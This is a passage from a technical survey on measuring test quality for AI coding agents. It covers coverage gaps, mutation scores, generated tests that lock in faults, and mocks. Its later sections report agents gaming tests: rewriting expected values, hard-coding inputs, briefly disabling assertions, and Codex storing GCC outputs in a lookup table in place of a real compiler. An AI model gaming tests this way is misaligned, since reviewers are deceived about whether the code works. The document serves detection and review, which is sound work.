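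*Measuring and Mitigating Gaps in Structural Testing* (Hossain and colleagues, 2023) reports coverage gaps of up to 51 percentage points in Java projects. In the worst case, about half of the code ran during testing without affecting any value the tests checked. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) notes that even mature test suites had considerable gaps. According to a description of the 2023 study's data and tools, suites with larger gaps were markedly worse at detecting faults.

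The 51 points are a maximum, though, and slicing tools make mistakes. Rahman and colleagues' tool, Veritas, therefore tests the code directly. For each branch outcome that the tests cover, it forces the program to take the other branch and reruns the tests that reached that decision. The outcome counts as checked if a test fails because of the change. Suite B would get no credit, since `delivery_fee` returns a number whichever branch it takes.

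On eleven Java projects, 18% of the covered outcomes could change without any test failing. The tests missed Veritas's changes to 19% of the outcomes that slicing counted as checked. But they also caught changes to 4,763 outcomes that slicing hadn't counted as checked, so the gap between covered and checked outcomes may be smaller than slicing suggests.

Rahman and colleagues inspected 22 of the unnoticed changes and found that half needed a new input rather than a stronger assertion. About a third left the program's results unchanged, as equivalent mutants do. A reviewer without the tool can try the method by hand on a few important decisions by reversing each condition and running the tests.

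### The oracle gap

Jain and colleagues compare coverage with mutation score. They define

oracle gap = coverage − mutation score

For the four suites and the seven mutants of `delivery_fee` used earlier, the gaps are:

| Suite | Line coverage | Mutation score | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| B | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| C | 100% | 57% | 43 points |
| D | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

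Unlike checked coverage, this measure reveals suite B's weakness. Coverage and mutation score are percentages of different things, so suite C's gap doesn't mean that 43% of the lines are unchecked. Jain and colleagues use only the sign and approximate size of the gap, mainly to find files whose coverage is unusually high for their mutation score.

A positive gap can also come from code that the tests never run, because mutants there always survive. Suppose the tests run 60 of 100 lines and kill 90 of 200 mutants. Coverage is 60% and the mutation score is 45%, so the oracle gap is 15 points, which looks like a shortage of assertions. But if only 120 of the mutants are in lines that the tests run, the mutation score for those lines is 90/120, or 75%. Jain and colleagues call the difference between coverage and this second score the covered oracle gap. Here it is −15 points, which suggests that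 the project needs tests for more of its code before it needs stronger assertions.

To see whether a large gap identifies weak tests, researchers inspected 26 files from popular Java projects with coverage above 80% and a mutation score below 20%. The tests for at least 12 files clearly lacked several assertions, and those for another 7 lacked one particular kind. The remaining 7 files were false alarms, caused, for example, by mutants that changed log messages. When the researchers removed assertions from the tests for 25 well-tested files, the covered gap widened on average. For one of those files, it grew from 29 points to about 41 when the ordinary unit tests had no assertions left.

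The gap between coverage and mutation score can widen even when somebody adds a useful test. In a file from the database library lmdbjava, a new test raised coverage from 88.6% to 99.6% but mutation score only from 41.1% to 47.9%, because it tried only the case in which nothing goes wrong. The gap grew from 47.5 to 51.6 points.

Like mutation testing, checked coverage and the oracle gap can't reveal a feature that the agent forgot. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) observes that such methods don't measure whether the tests check the behaviour that the documentation describes.

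### Coverage as a predictor of fault detection

The best-known evidence against using coverage to measure test quality is Inozemtseva and Holmes's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They assembled 31,000 suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs and used mutants as the faults. Larger suites tended to have higher coverage and catch more faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no better at predicting detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find untested code but is a poor target.

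Researchers disagree about whether to hold suite size fixed when studying how coverage relates to fault detection. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues argued against it in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Developers normally raise coverage by adding tests, so a larger suite is part of the improvement. Fixing the size can also leave little variation to study. If random suites of 500 tests all cover between 78% and 80% of a program, coverage can't explain much of the difference in the faults they catch.

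Across files, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between coverage and mutation score when they included every mutant, but only 0.15 when they included only mutants in lines that the tests ran. Coverage was therefore a good guide to how much code the tests couldn't check because they never ran it, but a poor guide to how well they checked the code they did run. Zhao and colleagues found a strong correlation between coverage and bug detection, which doesn't contradict this because they compared averages for whole models.

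Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment used tests that developers had written during ordinary work. An agent told to reach 90% coverage may choose whichever tests raise the figure with the least effort, which would probably make coverage an even worse predictor of the tests' effectiveness.

### Coverage in agents' pull requests

Dipongkor and colleagues collected 4,882 Java and Python pull requests written by agents. About half of those that changed the program didn't change the tests. The researchers measured coverage for merged pull requests in projects they could build. If an agent had changed tests, they ran the test suite on the same program code with and without those changes.

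| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with coverage results | 213 | 1,664 |
| Added lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests that changed both code and tests | 64 | 605 |
| Their average diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their average diff coverage with the agent's test changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share in which the agent's tests raised diff coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

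The last row understates how well the Java agents did, because many of their pull requests had no room to improve. Dipongkor and colleagues report that existing tests already gave 42.2% of them full diff coverage, which corresponds to 27 of the 64. If this reading is right, the agents' tests raised diff coverage in 23 of the other 37, or 62%.

Few of the Python pull requests had reached that ceiling. Of the Python pull requests without a gain, 74.8% contained new tests that didn't cover the agent's changes, and the researchers say they can't tell why. The tests didn't execute 58.4% of the added import lines and 54.1% of the added definitions. Python normally executes such lines when it loads a file, so it probably never loaded many of the changed files. The researchers suggest the agents may have tested other code, but some of the tests may instead have failed to start in the researchers'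 set-up.

The study has no human baseline, but Milanese and colleagues provide one for Java. For pull requests that changed both code and tests in a typical project, they estimate that the test suite ran 51.3% of the added lines when an agent took part and 48.1% when none did. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the true difference could be from 3 points worse for agents to 9 points better. Untested new code is evidently common with or without an agent.

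In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they reached, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. The gap might mean that agents test the easy parts of a class, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

Alves and Teixeira's *Test Coverage of Code Changes in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) compared Python pull requests by AI alone, by people and AI together, and by people alone. According to Milanese and colleagues, the AI-only group had higher diff coverage than the human-only group, while assertion quality was broadly similar in all three. The comparison pools many projects, so some of the difference may reflect which projects use agents most.

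*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) measured total coverage before and after 531 commits that added tests to three TypeScript projects. Agents wrote only 59 of those commits. Depending on the project, statement coverage changed by an average of 0 to 0.07 percentage points per agent commit and −0.09 to 0 per human commit. The average change in branch coverage was higher for agents in two projects and for people in the third. The paper concludes that agents do about as well as people or better, but total coverage is a poor basis for that conclusion, because a single commit hardly changes it and a commit that adds program code along with tests can lower it.

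Total coverage can also be inflated by accident. In Milanese and colleagues' data, it rose in 59.7% of agents' pull requests that changed both code and tests, compared with 49.8% of people's. But their measure counts test classes as part of the code it measures, and they attribute most of the difference to the test code that agents added.

No published study appears to have measured how often agents inflate coverage deliberately. These four studies record symptoms that an agent can also produce by mistake, such as new tests that miss the new code. In more than half of the Codex runs that Pasternak and colleagues examined, Codex never measured coverage, so it can't have been aiming for a particular figure. New exclusions would be stronger evidence of intent, but Dipongkor and colleagues' formula leaves out any line that the coverage tool ignores, so exclusions would raise diff coverage without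 showing up in the results. Researchers could look for deliberate inflation by giving agents the same task with and without a coverage target and counting the exclusions they add in each case.

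## Checking that tests expect the right behaviour

A suite can run every line, kill every mutant and still require the wrong answer. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which wrote `total > 50` for a rule of 50 or more, copies several of the function's results into a test:

```python
def test_copied_values():
    assert delivery_fee(60, False) == 0
    assert delivery_fee(51, False) == 0
    assert delivery_fee(50, False) == 5   # the rule says 0
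    assert delivery_fee(20, False) == 5
    assert delivery_fee(60, True) == 5
```

All five assertions pass, with 100% line and branch coverage. When a tool applies the seven kinds of mutant from the earlier table to this faulty function, the assertions kill them all, including the one that repairs the function by changing `>` to `>=`.

If a reviewer corrects the third assertion to expect 0, it fails on the current code and has to be left out of mutation testing. The other four assertions kill six of the seven mutants, so the correction lowers the test's mutation score from 100% to 86%.

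### How often generated tests lock in a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify a test by running it on both the faulty code and the correct code. For the fault in `total > 50`, the four possible results look like this:

| Test | Faulty code | Correct code | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert delivery_fee(50, False) == 0` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
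| `assert delivery_fee(50, False) == 5` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `assert delivery_fee(60, False) == 0` | passes | passes | weak |
| `assert delivery_fee(50, False) == 3` | fails | fails | invalid |

"Weak" here means only that the test can't detect this particular fault.

The researchers planted faults in 145 merged pull requests from three large Python libraries. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a language model could expose with a test within eight attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote a test for each faulty version. It received the code from before and after the change, and had up to six rounds to make the test pass and cover the changed lines.

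| Class | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Ordinary test generators discard any test that fails on the current code, so they remove every test that reveals a fault along with the invalid ones. Of the tests that remain, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas expect the faulty behaviour.

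In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. A reviewer short of time could therefore start with the tests that expect errors.

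The researchers also carried each fault and its test forward through the project's later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. A high rate was likely because nobody in the simulation looked for the faults or revised the generated tests. The results from the developers' own later tests are more informative. Those tests exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

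The faults were mutants, some of them unrealistically obvious. A stronger model than Haiku might do better. Haiku also worked only from the code and its changes, while a coding agent usually has a written request too.

### Whether models follow the code or the intention

In an earlier study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis showed language models a Java method and a test with a correct assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The method contained a fault in half of these trials, but the right answer was always "yes" because a fault doesn't change what the method is supposed to do.

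With the documentation and the surrounding class in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty. The newer GPT-5-mini did better overall, but its acceptance rate fell further, from 92% to 65%. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs didn't change the pattern.

Descriptive names did help. One of the developers' tests was called `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which states the intended behaviour. When the researchers replaced test and variable names with labels like `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%.

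These results are about judging assertions. When Konstantinou and colleagues had models write assertions, they used only correct code, so that experiment can't show what the models would have written for faulty code.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied faulty code, with models writing both the programs and the tests. They distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and a correct reference program give different outputs. It detects the fault if its assertion also rejects the faulty output. An order of exactly 50 triggers the fault in `total > 50`, but a test that expects the faulty program's fee of 5 doesn't detect it.

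Five models wrote solutions to short Python tasks, and the researchers selected 6,066 hard-to-trigger faults. They built test suites by drawing tests at random from a model-written pool and keeping each one that raised coverage or mutation score, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. On average, these suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected only 1% to 2%.

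These rates are lower than they would be for ordinary mistakes because the researchers removed 59% of the faulty programs as too easy to expose, then kept only the hardest fault for each task. But a lack of suitable inputs, the main problem in *TestSuiteBench*, doesn't explain the gap between triggering a fault and detecting it.

### Tests that go stale

A test can also lose its value when the specification changes. Suppose the shop raises the limit for free delivery from 50 to 75, and an agent updates the function correctly. Two lines of suite D fail because they expect free delivery for orders of 50 and 60. The agent changes both expected values to 5, which is right under the new rule, and the suite passes again.

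All four assertions now expect a fee of 5, so they would pass if the function always returned 5. The assertion for the bulky order of 60 never failed, so the agent had no reason to look at it. It used to check that bulky orders are charged for delivery, but an order of 60 is now charged whether it is bulky or not. The suite's score on the seven kinds of mutant falls from 100% to 29%, although every expected value is correct.

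Agents did worst on this kind of test in the benchmark by Shang and colleagues mentioned earlier. A reviewer can find such tests by comparing the mutants killed before and after the change. Here the suite used to kill the mutant without `and not bulky` but no longer does, which points to the stale line. Changing the order in that line from 60 to 80 repairs it, and the suite also needs orders of 75 and 80 that ship free.

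Having an agent rewrite the whole suite risks losing valid tests, including expected values that somebody has already checked. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) found that when a program's behaviour changed, models produced 9.7 new tests on average and dropped 8.8 that had been valid. When only the form of the code changed, they dropped more (10.9), and the new suites had lower coverage. The models wrote tests separately for each version, so the study doesn't show how well they update an existing suite.

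### Tests that check their own mocks

A mock is another place where an expected value can come from the wrong source. Suppose the shop now gets its delivery prices from a carrier's web service:

```python
def order_total(total, bulky, carrier):
    return total + carrier.quote(total, bulky)

def test_order_total():
    carrier = Mock()
    carrier.quote.return_value = 5
    assert order_total(60, True, carrier) == 65
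```

This test checks that `order_total` adds the fee, but it can't show that the carrier charges 5 for a bulky order, because the test supplied that number. It would also pass if the real service quoted prices in cents, or if the carrier had renamed `quote`, since a plain Python mock accepts any method name. If the test mocked `order_total` as well, it would check only its own mocks, like the earlier test of a mocked `delivery_fee`.

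Mocking is reasonable when the real component is slow, costly or unpredictable. A mock lets a test run without charging a credit card, and is often the easiest way to find out what the shop does when the carrier's service is down. But the mock has to match the real component, and it can stop matching when the real code changes. Python's `create_autospec` builds a mock that rejects unknown method names and wrong arguments, which would catch the renamed method but not the prices in cents. To catch those, the project needs at least one test that calls the real service or uses a recorded response from it.

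To find out whether a component of the project is tested only through mocks, a reviewer can replace its functions with stubs, as in the earlier method, and run the whole suite. If nothing fails, no test depends on what the real component does.

Hora and Robbes, in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. Part of this gap comes from differences between projects. The researchers therefore also compared agents with other authors in the same repository:

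| Repositories | Agents (median) | Other authors (median) | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% | small |
| 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% | negligible |

The study counts any commit that adds at least one name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". It doesn't adjust for commit size, so agents would score higher just by adding more test code per commit. It also doesn't measure how much the tests check, so a higher rate of mocking isn't by itself evidence of worse tests.

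Hora and Robbes also report that agents use a narrower range of stand-ins. For instance, people had used fakes (simplified but working versions of a component) in 57% of the repositories, and agents in 32%. But a repository counts if it contains at least one example, and people had usually made many more test commits, so they had more chances to use each kind.

Written instructions may help. The browser-use project tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. The researchers found only five agent commits with mocks there, and two of those seemed to break the rule. In October 2025, only about 12% of the `CLAUDE.md` instruction files on GitHub mentioned mocks, while about 91% mentioned tests.

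### Taking expected values from the specification

The most direct remedy for copied values is to work out the expected results before looking at the code:

1. List each rule in the request, including exceptions.
2. For each rule, choose inputs at the limit and on either side of it, plus combinations such as a large order that is also bulky.
3. Work out each answer from the request and note the sentence it comes from.
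4. Run the tests, and for every failure, go back to that sentence before changing the code or the test.

For the shop's original rule, the second step gives orders of 49, 50 and 51, and the third gives fees of 5, 0 and 0. The test for 50 then fails on code that uses `total > 50`.

Among the approaches reviewed in *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% give the model the program under test when it writes an oracle, while 30% give it a specification and 20% give it documentation. One tool, AugmenTest, infers a method's intended behaviour from its documentation and developers' comments, according to *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025).

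Some evidence suggests that tests catch more faults when the model writing them can't see the code. Charoosaei and colleagues cite a study in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote tests from faulty code. Hamidi and colleagues took inputs that triggered faults, hid the code, and had a model write new assertions from the task description. For suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and the best result was 28.6%.

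For suites chosen by line or branch coverage, the new assertions made no difference in any of the 40 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to changing only the assertions, not the inputs. But that was also true of the suites that improved, so the result remains puzzling, and the average gain is weak support for the method.

Writing tests from a description also produces mistakes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeCon*, found that 62.4% of the assertions that four older models wrote from short task descriptions were wrong or couldn't run. *TestSuiteBench* showed that current models do far better with a detailed specification. These mistakes are also easier to notice than expected values copied from faulty code, because they usually make the test fail on correct code, while a copied value lets the test pass on the faulty code.

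The method can't settle a question that the request leaves open. If a discount reduces an order from 52 to 48, it's unclear from the rule about "orders of 50 or more" whether delivery is free. The agent should ask rather than run the program and use its output as the expected result.

### Using a separate author

A second person or agent can write the tests from the request without seeing the code. In the earlier invented example, a second reader cut the risk of a shared misreading from 10% to at most 1%, but only because the two readers were independent. Two sessions of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the second session repeated 60% of the first one's misreadings, the same mistake would be in both the code and the tests 6% of the time.

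Using different models to write the code and the tests should help, although the three models in *TestSuiteBench* missed many of the same faults. An ambiguous request can mislead both people and models, so it still needs clarifying even when a separate author writes the tests.

The arrangement also fails if the second author can see the code while repairing the tests. An agent that reads `total > 50` and then runs a failing test for an order of 50 can easily make the test pass by changing its expected result to match the code.

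### Property-based and metamorphic tests

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for many inputs, and a tool generates the inputs. A metamorphic test compares the results for related inputs, so it can work even if nobody knows the correct result for any of them. For example, adding a filter to a search should never produce more results.

The table shows which of three faults in `delivery_fee` each of four such rules would catch if a test tried every whole-number total from 0 to 200. The second and fourth rules are metamorphic in this sense.

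| Rule | `total > 50` | Bulky rule forgotten | Fees swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every non-bulky order from 50 up ships free | caught | missed | caught |
| A larger order never pays more for delivery | missed | missed | caught |
| The fee is always 0 or 5 | missed | missed | missed |
| All bulky orders pay the same fee | missed | caught | missed |

Only the first rule catches the wrong limit, because it contains the number 50. An agent that had misread the request would probably write the same mistake into that rule. The other three rules are less likely to contain the misreading, but they are too general to expose it.

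The choice of inputs also matters. A tool that picked 100 whole-number order totals at random between 1 and 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of trying exactly 50, so the tester should add limits like this one by hand.

*DeCon* looks for wrong assertions by checking them against postconditions, which are statements that must be true whenever the function finishes. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes the postconditions from the task description, and the method discards any that contradict the description's worked examples. It then rejects every assertion that contradicts a remaining postcondition. With GPT-4, this removed 65.5% of the wrong assertions and 6.5% of the correct ones.

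With GPT-3.5's postconditions, the surviving assertions kept 96.4% of their ability to find faults when the method used the worked examples, but only 22.5% when it didn't. A request that includes two or three examples with their correct results therefore gives an agent something to test its own rules against. For the shop, the most useful example would be an order of exactly 50.

Metamorphic tests have received less attention than assertions. In the review of research on oracles from language models, 58% of the contributions produced assertions and 19% produced metamorphic relations. It is unclear how often coding agents write good metamorphic tests.

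### Comparing with a reference implementation

If another program is known to behave correctly, a tester can run it and the new code on the same inputs and compare the results. The other program might be the previous version, an established library, or a slow but simple solution. No one has to write an expected value for each input, so the comparison can cover thousands of inputs. This method suits refactoring, speed improvements and translation into another programming language, where the behaviour should stay the same.

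A new feature usually has no reference program to compare it with. When the shop raises its limit from 50 to 75, the old program still gives the right fee for orders below 50 and for orders of 75 or more, but the wrong fee for those in between. If an agent writes the reference program itself, it may misread the requirement the same way in both programs, and they will then give the same wrong fee.

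A difference doesn't always mean the new program is wrong. Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that a defect in their reference solutions could have led them to classify correct programs as faulty. The two programs may also return the same results in different but equally valid orders, and the comparison then has to ignore order.

### Reviewing expected values by hand

Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check expected values against the specification or the pull request's description, and not against the program's current output. An agent can make this easier by listing each input and expected result beside the sentence that justifies it:

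| Order | Expected fee | Reason in the request |
|---|---|---|
| 50, not bulky | 5 | "orders of 50 or more ship free" |
| 60, bulky | 5 | "unless they are bulky" |

The error in the first row is much easier to see here than in the test code. A descriptive test name such as `test_order_of_exactly_50_pays_for_delivery` also makes the error easier to see, because the name contradicts the rule.

The reviewer still has to compare each value with the quoted sentence, because an agent can attach a plausible reason to a wrong value. Claude Code wrote an average of 299 tests per project in the 240-project experiment, and nobody is likely to check that many carefully. It makes sense to start with values at limits, combinations of conditions and expected errors, and to check every expected value in code that handles money or access.

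Some values, such as the output of a long numerical calculation, are too complicated to check by eye. A reviewer can ask for a smaller case that a person can solve on paper, or for a comparison with an independent program. If the agent can offer only the number its own code printed, the test may still help detect later changes, but it is no evidence that the number is right.

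## Detecting changes made only to get a pass

Correct expected values help only if the agent doesn't change them and writes code that follows the rule behind them. An agent can instead change the test, the settings or the code just enough to make a failing test pass. That pass is a gamed result, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Edits to tests and settings usually show up in the list of changes, but code that fits only the tests can look ordinary until somebody tries other inputs.

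### Edits to existing tests, reference files and settings

The command `git diff --name-status main...agent-branch` lists every file in a change, with a letter that shows whether the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed it. A reviewer should read every edit to an existing test, reference file or settings file, and every new settings file, because new settings can override the old ones.

In the earlier example, `delivery_fee` ignores `bulky`, so a bulky order of 60 ships free. The table shows ways to stop `assert delivery_fee(60, True) == 5` from failing without fixing the function. People also make each of these edits for good reasons.

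| Edit | Why the fault disappears from view | A legitimate reason |
|---|---|---|
| delete the assertion | nothing checks a large bulky order | the shop has dropped the rule, or another test repeats the check |
| skip the test, or mark it as an expected failure | the runner no longer reports a failure | the test needs a service that this machine can't reach |
| change the expected fee from 5 to 0 | the test now requires the wrong fee | the rule has changed |
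| change the order from 60 to 40 | an order of 40 pays for delivery anyway | the limit has changed, and the old input no longer tests the rule |
| accept any fee within 5 of the expected one | a fee of 0 counts as close enough to 5 | calculations differ very slightly between machines, which justifies a tiny tolerance |
| regenerate a reference file from current output | the file now contains the wrong fee | the request asks for different output |
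| shorten the list of tests to run | the test never runs | slow tests have moved to a separate job |

An edited test alone is not evidence of gaming. In a study of 9,704 pull requests, Milanese and colleagues found that when the program and its tests changed together, agents more often added tests, while people more often modified and deleted existing ones. A rule that flagged every modified or deleted test would probably flag people more often than agents.

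Running the old version of each edited test on the new code narrows the list. If the old version passes, the agent didn't need the edit to get a pass, though the edit may still have weakened the test. If the old version fails, a reviewer should be able to tell from the request why its expectation no longer holds. For example, the shop's new limit of 75 was the reason for two failures in suite D.

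Counting tests or assertions before and after the change is not enough. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave agents 50 safeguards, such as access checks, each with a fault that a correct test caught. The agents couldn't edit the faulty code, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. They had earlier repaired ten tests that really were out of date and kept notes on how they did it. When agents with these notes made a safeguard's test pass, they rewrote the expected value in 79% of cases and moved the input away from the fault in another 20%. No Claude model deleted a test or an assertion to get a pass.

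In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. Agents with notes hid the fault in 33 of 60 attempts, and 30 of the resulting tests required that an unknown role be allowed to delete things. Agents without notes hid it in none of 15 attempts. The agents couldn't edit the program, so the experiment can't show how often they would edit a test if they could also special-case the code.

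The final list of changes can also miss a temporary edit. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) recorded every command that agents ran and found three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 disabled an assertion, ran the tests and then restored the file. Such an edit may be innocent, since it shows whether everything else passes, but it appears only in the command record.

### Special cases and swallowed errors in the program

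An agent that leaves the tests alone can fit the program to them instead. This version of `delivery_fee` passes all four lines of suite D:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, bulky):
    if total == 60 and bulky:
        return 5
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

To find code like this, a reviewer can search the added program lines for values that appear in the tests. The search finds 0, 5, 50 and 60. The first three belong there because they come from the shop's rule, but 60 appears nowhere in the request. Legitimate programs also contain many constants and exceptions, such as tax rates and the rules for leap years, but someone should be able to say where each one comes from.

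Changing the input slightly, in a way that shouldn't matter under the rule, confirms the suspicion. A bulky order of 61 should still cost 5 to deliver, but this function returns 0. One change may not be enough. If the agent had written `if bulky and 55 < total < 65`, the search for 60 would find nothing and the order of 61 would get the right fee, but a bulky order of 200 would get the wrong one.

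Ghosh tested an automatic search of this kind on 44 runs in which agents had special-cased their code and 202 honest runs. It caught 20 of the 44 (45%) and raised no false alarms. It missed special cases that didn't repeat a test's values, such as a rule for all-zero inputs.

Some gamed code contains no suspicious value. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one compressed snapshot had to be smaller than another. The agent's code cut off the end of the data whenever it was too long. This corrupted the snapshot, but the test compared only the two lengths. Decompressing the snapshot and comparing the result with the original data would expose the problem.

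Swallowed errors are another thing to look for. Suppose the shop gets its fees from a carrier:

```python
def carrier_fee(total, bulky, carrier):
    try:
        return carrier.quote(total, bulky)["fee"]
    except Exception:
        return 5
```

If the carrier's answers label the amount "price" instead of "fee", every lookup fails. The function discards the error and returns 5, so a test that uses a recorded answer of 5 passes. Changing the recorded answer to 7 reveals the problem, because the function still returns 5. A standard fee may be a sensible fallback when the carrier's service is down, but the code should catch only errors caused by an outage and log each one.

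### Running the original tests in a clean environment

An agent usually runs its tests in a workspace that it can change. A submission that can alter the test runner can also alter the result that the runner reports, so a pass from that workspace is weak evidence. The reviewer should repeat the run somewhere the change can't affect the tests:

1. Start a fresh container (an isolated environment built from a fixed recipe) using the recipe on the main branch.
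2. Copy in the tests, reference files and settings from the main branch, and only the program files from the agent's change. If the change adds an outside library, review it before installing it.
3. Run the tests with the project's usual command, and store the results where the submitted code can't write.
4. Check that as many tests ran as on the main branch, and look for the sentence in the request that explains each failure.

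The agent's new and edited tests can run separately afterwards.

Ghosh used a similar arrangement. Each agent worked in a container without network access. Ghosh's software copied the files out only after the container had stopped, and the tests that decided the verdict ran in new containers.

A clean run undoes any edits to tests and settings but leaves special cases in the program. The function that checks for an order of 60 still passes the original suite D. In each of 55 gamed runs that Ghosh analysed, the agent had special-cased the program and left no edited test behind.

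### Held-out tests and SpecBench

Held-out tests check the same requirements as the visible ones, but the agent never sees them, so it can't fit its code to them. The usual measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The function with the special case passes all four visible tests in suite D. Suppose the held-out tests cover a bulky order of 200, a bulky order of 20, and ordinary orders of 49 and 51. The function fails only the first, so its held-out pass rate is 75%, and the gap between its visible and held-out pass rates is 25 percentage points.

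*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 large programming tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel with one of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both in the same query. The reference solutions pass both sets, so the held-out tests aren't impossible.

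The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and several open-weight models. Nearly all scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

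In the clearest case of gaming, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The table identified each test program by a code calculated from its full text, so adding a comment to a program would probably have made the lookup fail.

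The way attempts were selected contributed to this result. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run kept the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. Anyone who asks for several attempts and keeps the one with the most passes also risks choosing a gamed solution over a real one.

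### Whether the gap measures gaming

Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap as a reflection of gaming, but an honest agent might also produce one by building each feature correctly and failing to make them work together. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that the gap measures a difference in test outcomes, whereas other methods detect hard-coded answers or altered tests directly.

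In the shop example, suppose an agent misreads the request and thinks that bulky orders ship free from 100 upwards. Its code passes suite D and fails only the held-out bulky order of 200, so its gap is 25 points, the same as for the function that special-cases an order of 60. Of these two functions, only the one based on the misreading gives the right fee for a bulky order of 70.

Much of the evidence in SpecBench supports the objection. On the database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its separate features couldn't share information about the tables. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate gaming. When they sorted the generated programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits and far more failures to combine features. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out results, as one would expect if the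 held-out tests are simply harder.

The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents could combine features but had no reason to, this should have shrunk the gap. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

Another compiler gives an idea of how large the gap can be without any gaming of the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision for a different project with its own test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for the C compiler and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The held-out score was lower mostly because the compiler failed to reject invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues count the 14.5-point difference as reward hacking, their term for gaming. But nobody had developed this compiler against SpecBench, so its code can't have been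 fitted to the visible tests. About half of the held-out tests came from the suite it was built to pass, which should have made the gap smaller.

Subtracting 14.5 points from every other gap would be wrong, because this compiler came from a much larger effort. A better comparison would be to run the same agent on the same task with and without access to the visible tests. If the gap were about as large without access, the main cause would be that the held-out tests are harder.

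A large gap is a good reason for a reviewer to reject the code, since the program doesn't do what the specification requires. Somebody still has to read the code behind the failures or alter the visible inputs to find out whether the agent gamed the tests. Small gaps also need careful interpretation, because the database task has only 11 held-out tests and a single failure accounts for about 9 percentage points.

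Dividing one set of tests at random into visible and held-out parts avoids the difference in difficulty. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) used a fixed 70/30 split of this kind. But a random split may leave nearly identical tests on both sides, so code that crudely special-cases the visible tests could also pass the held-out ones.

### Tasks with contradictory tests

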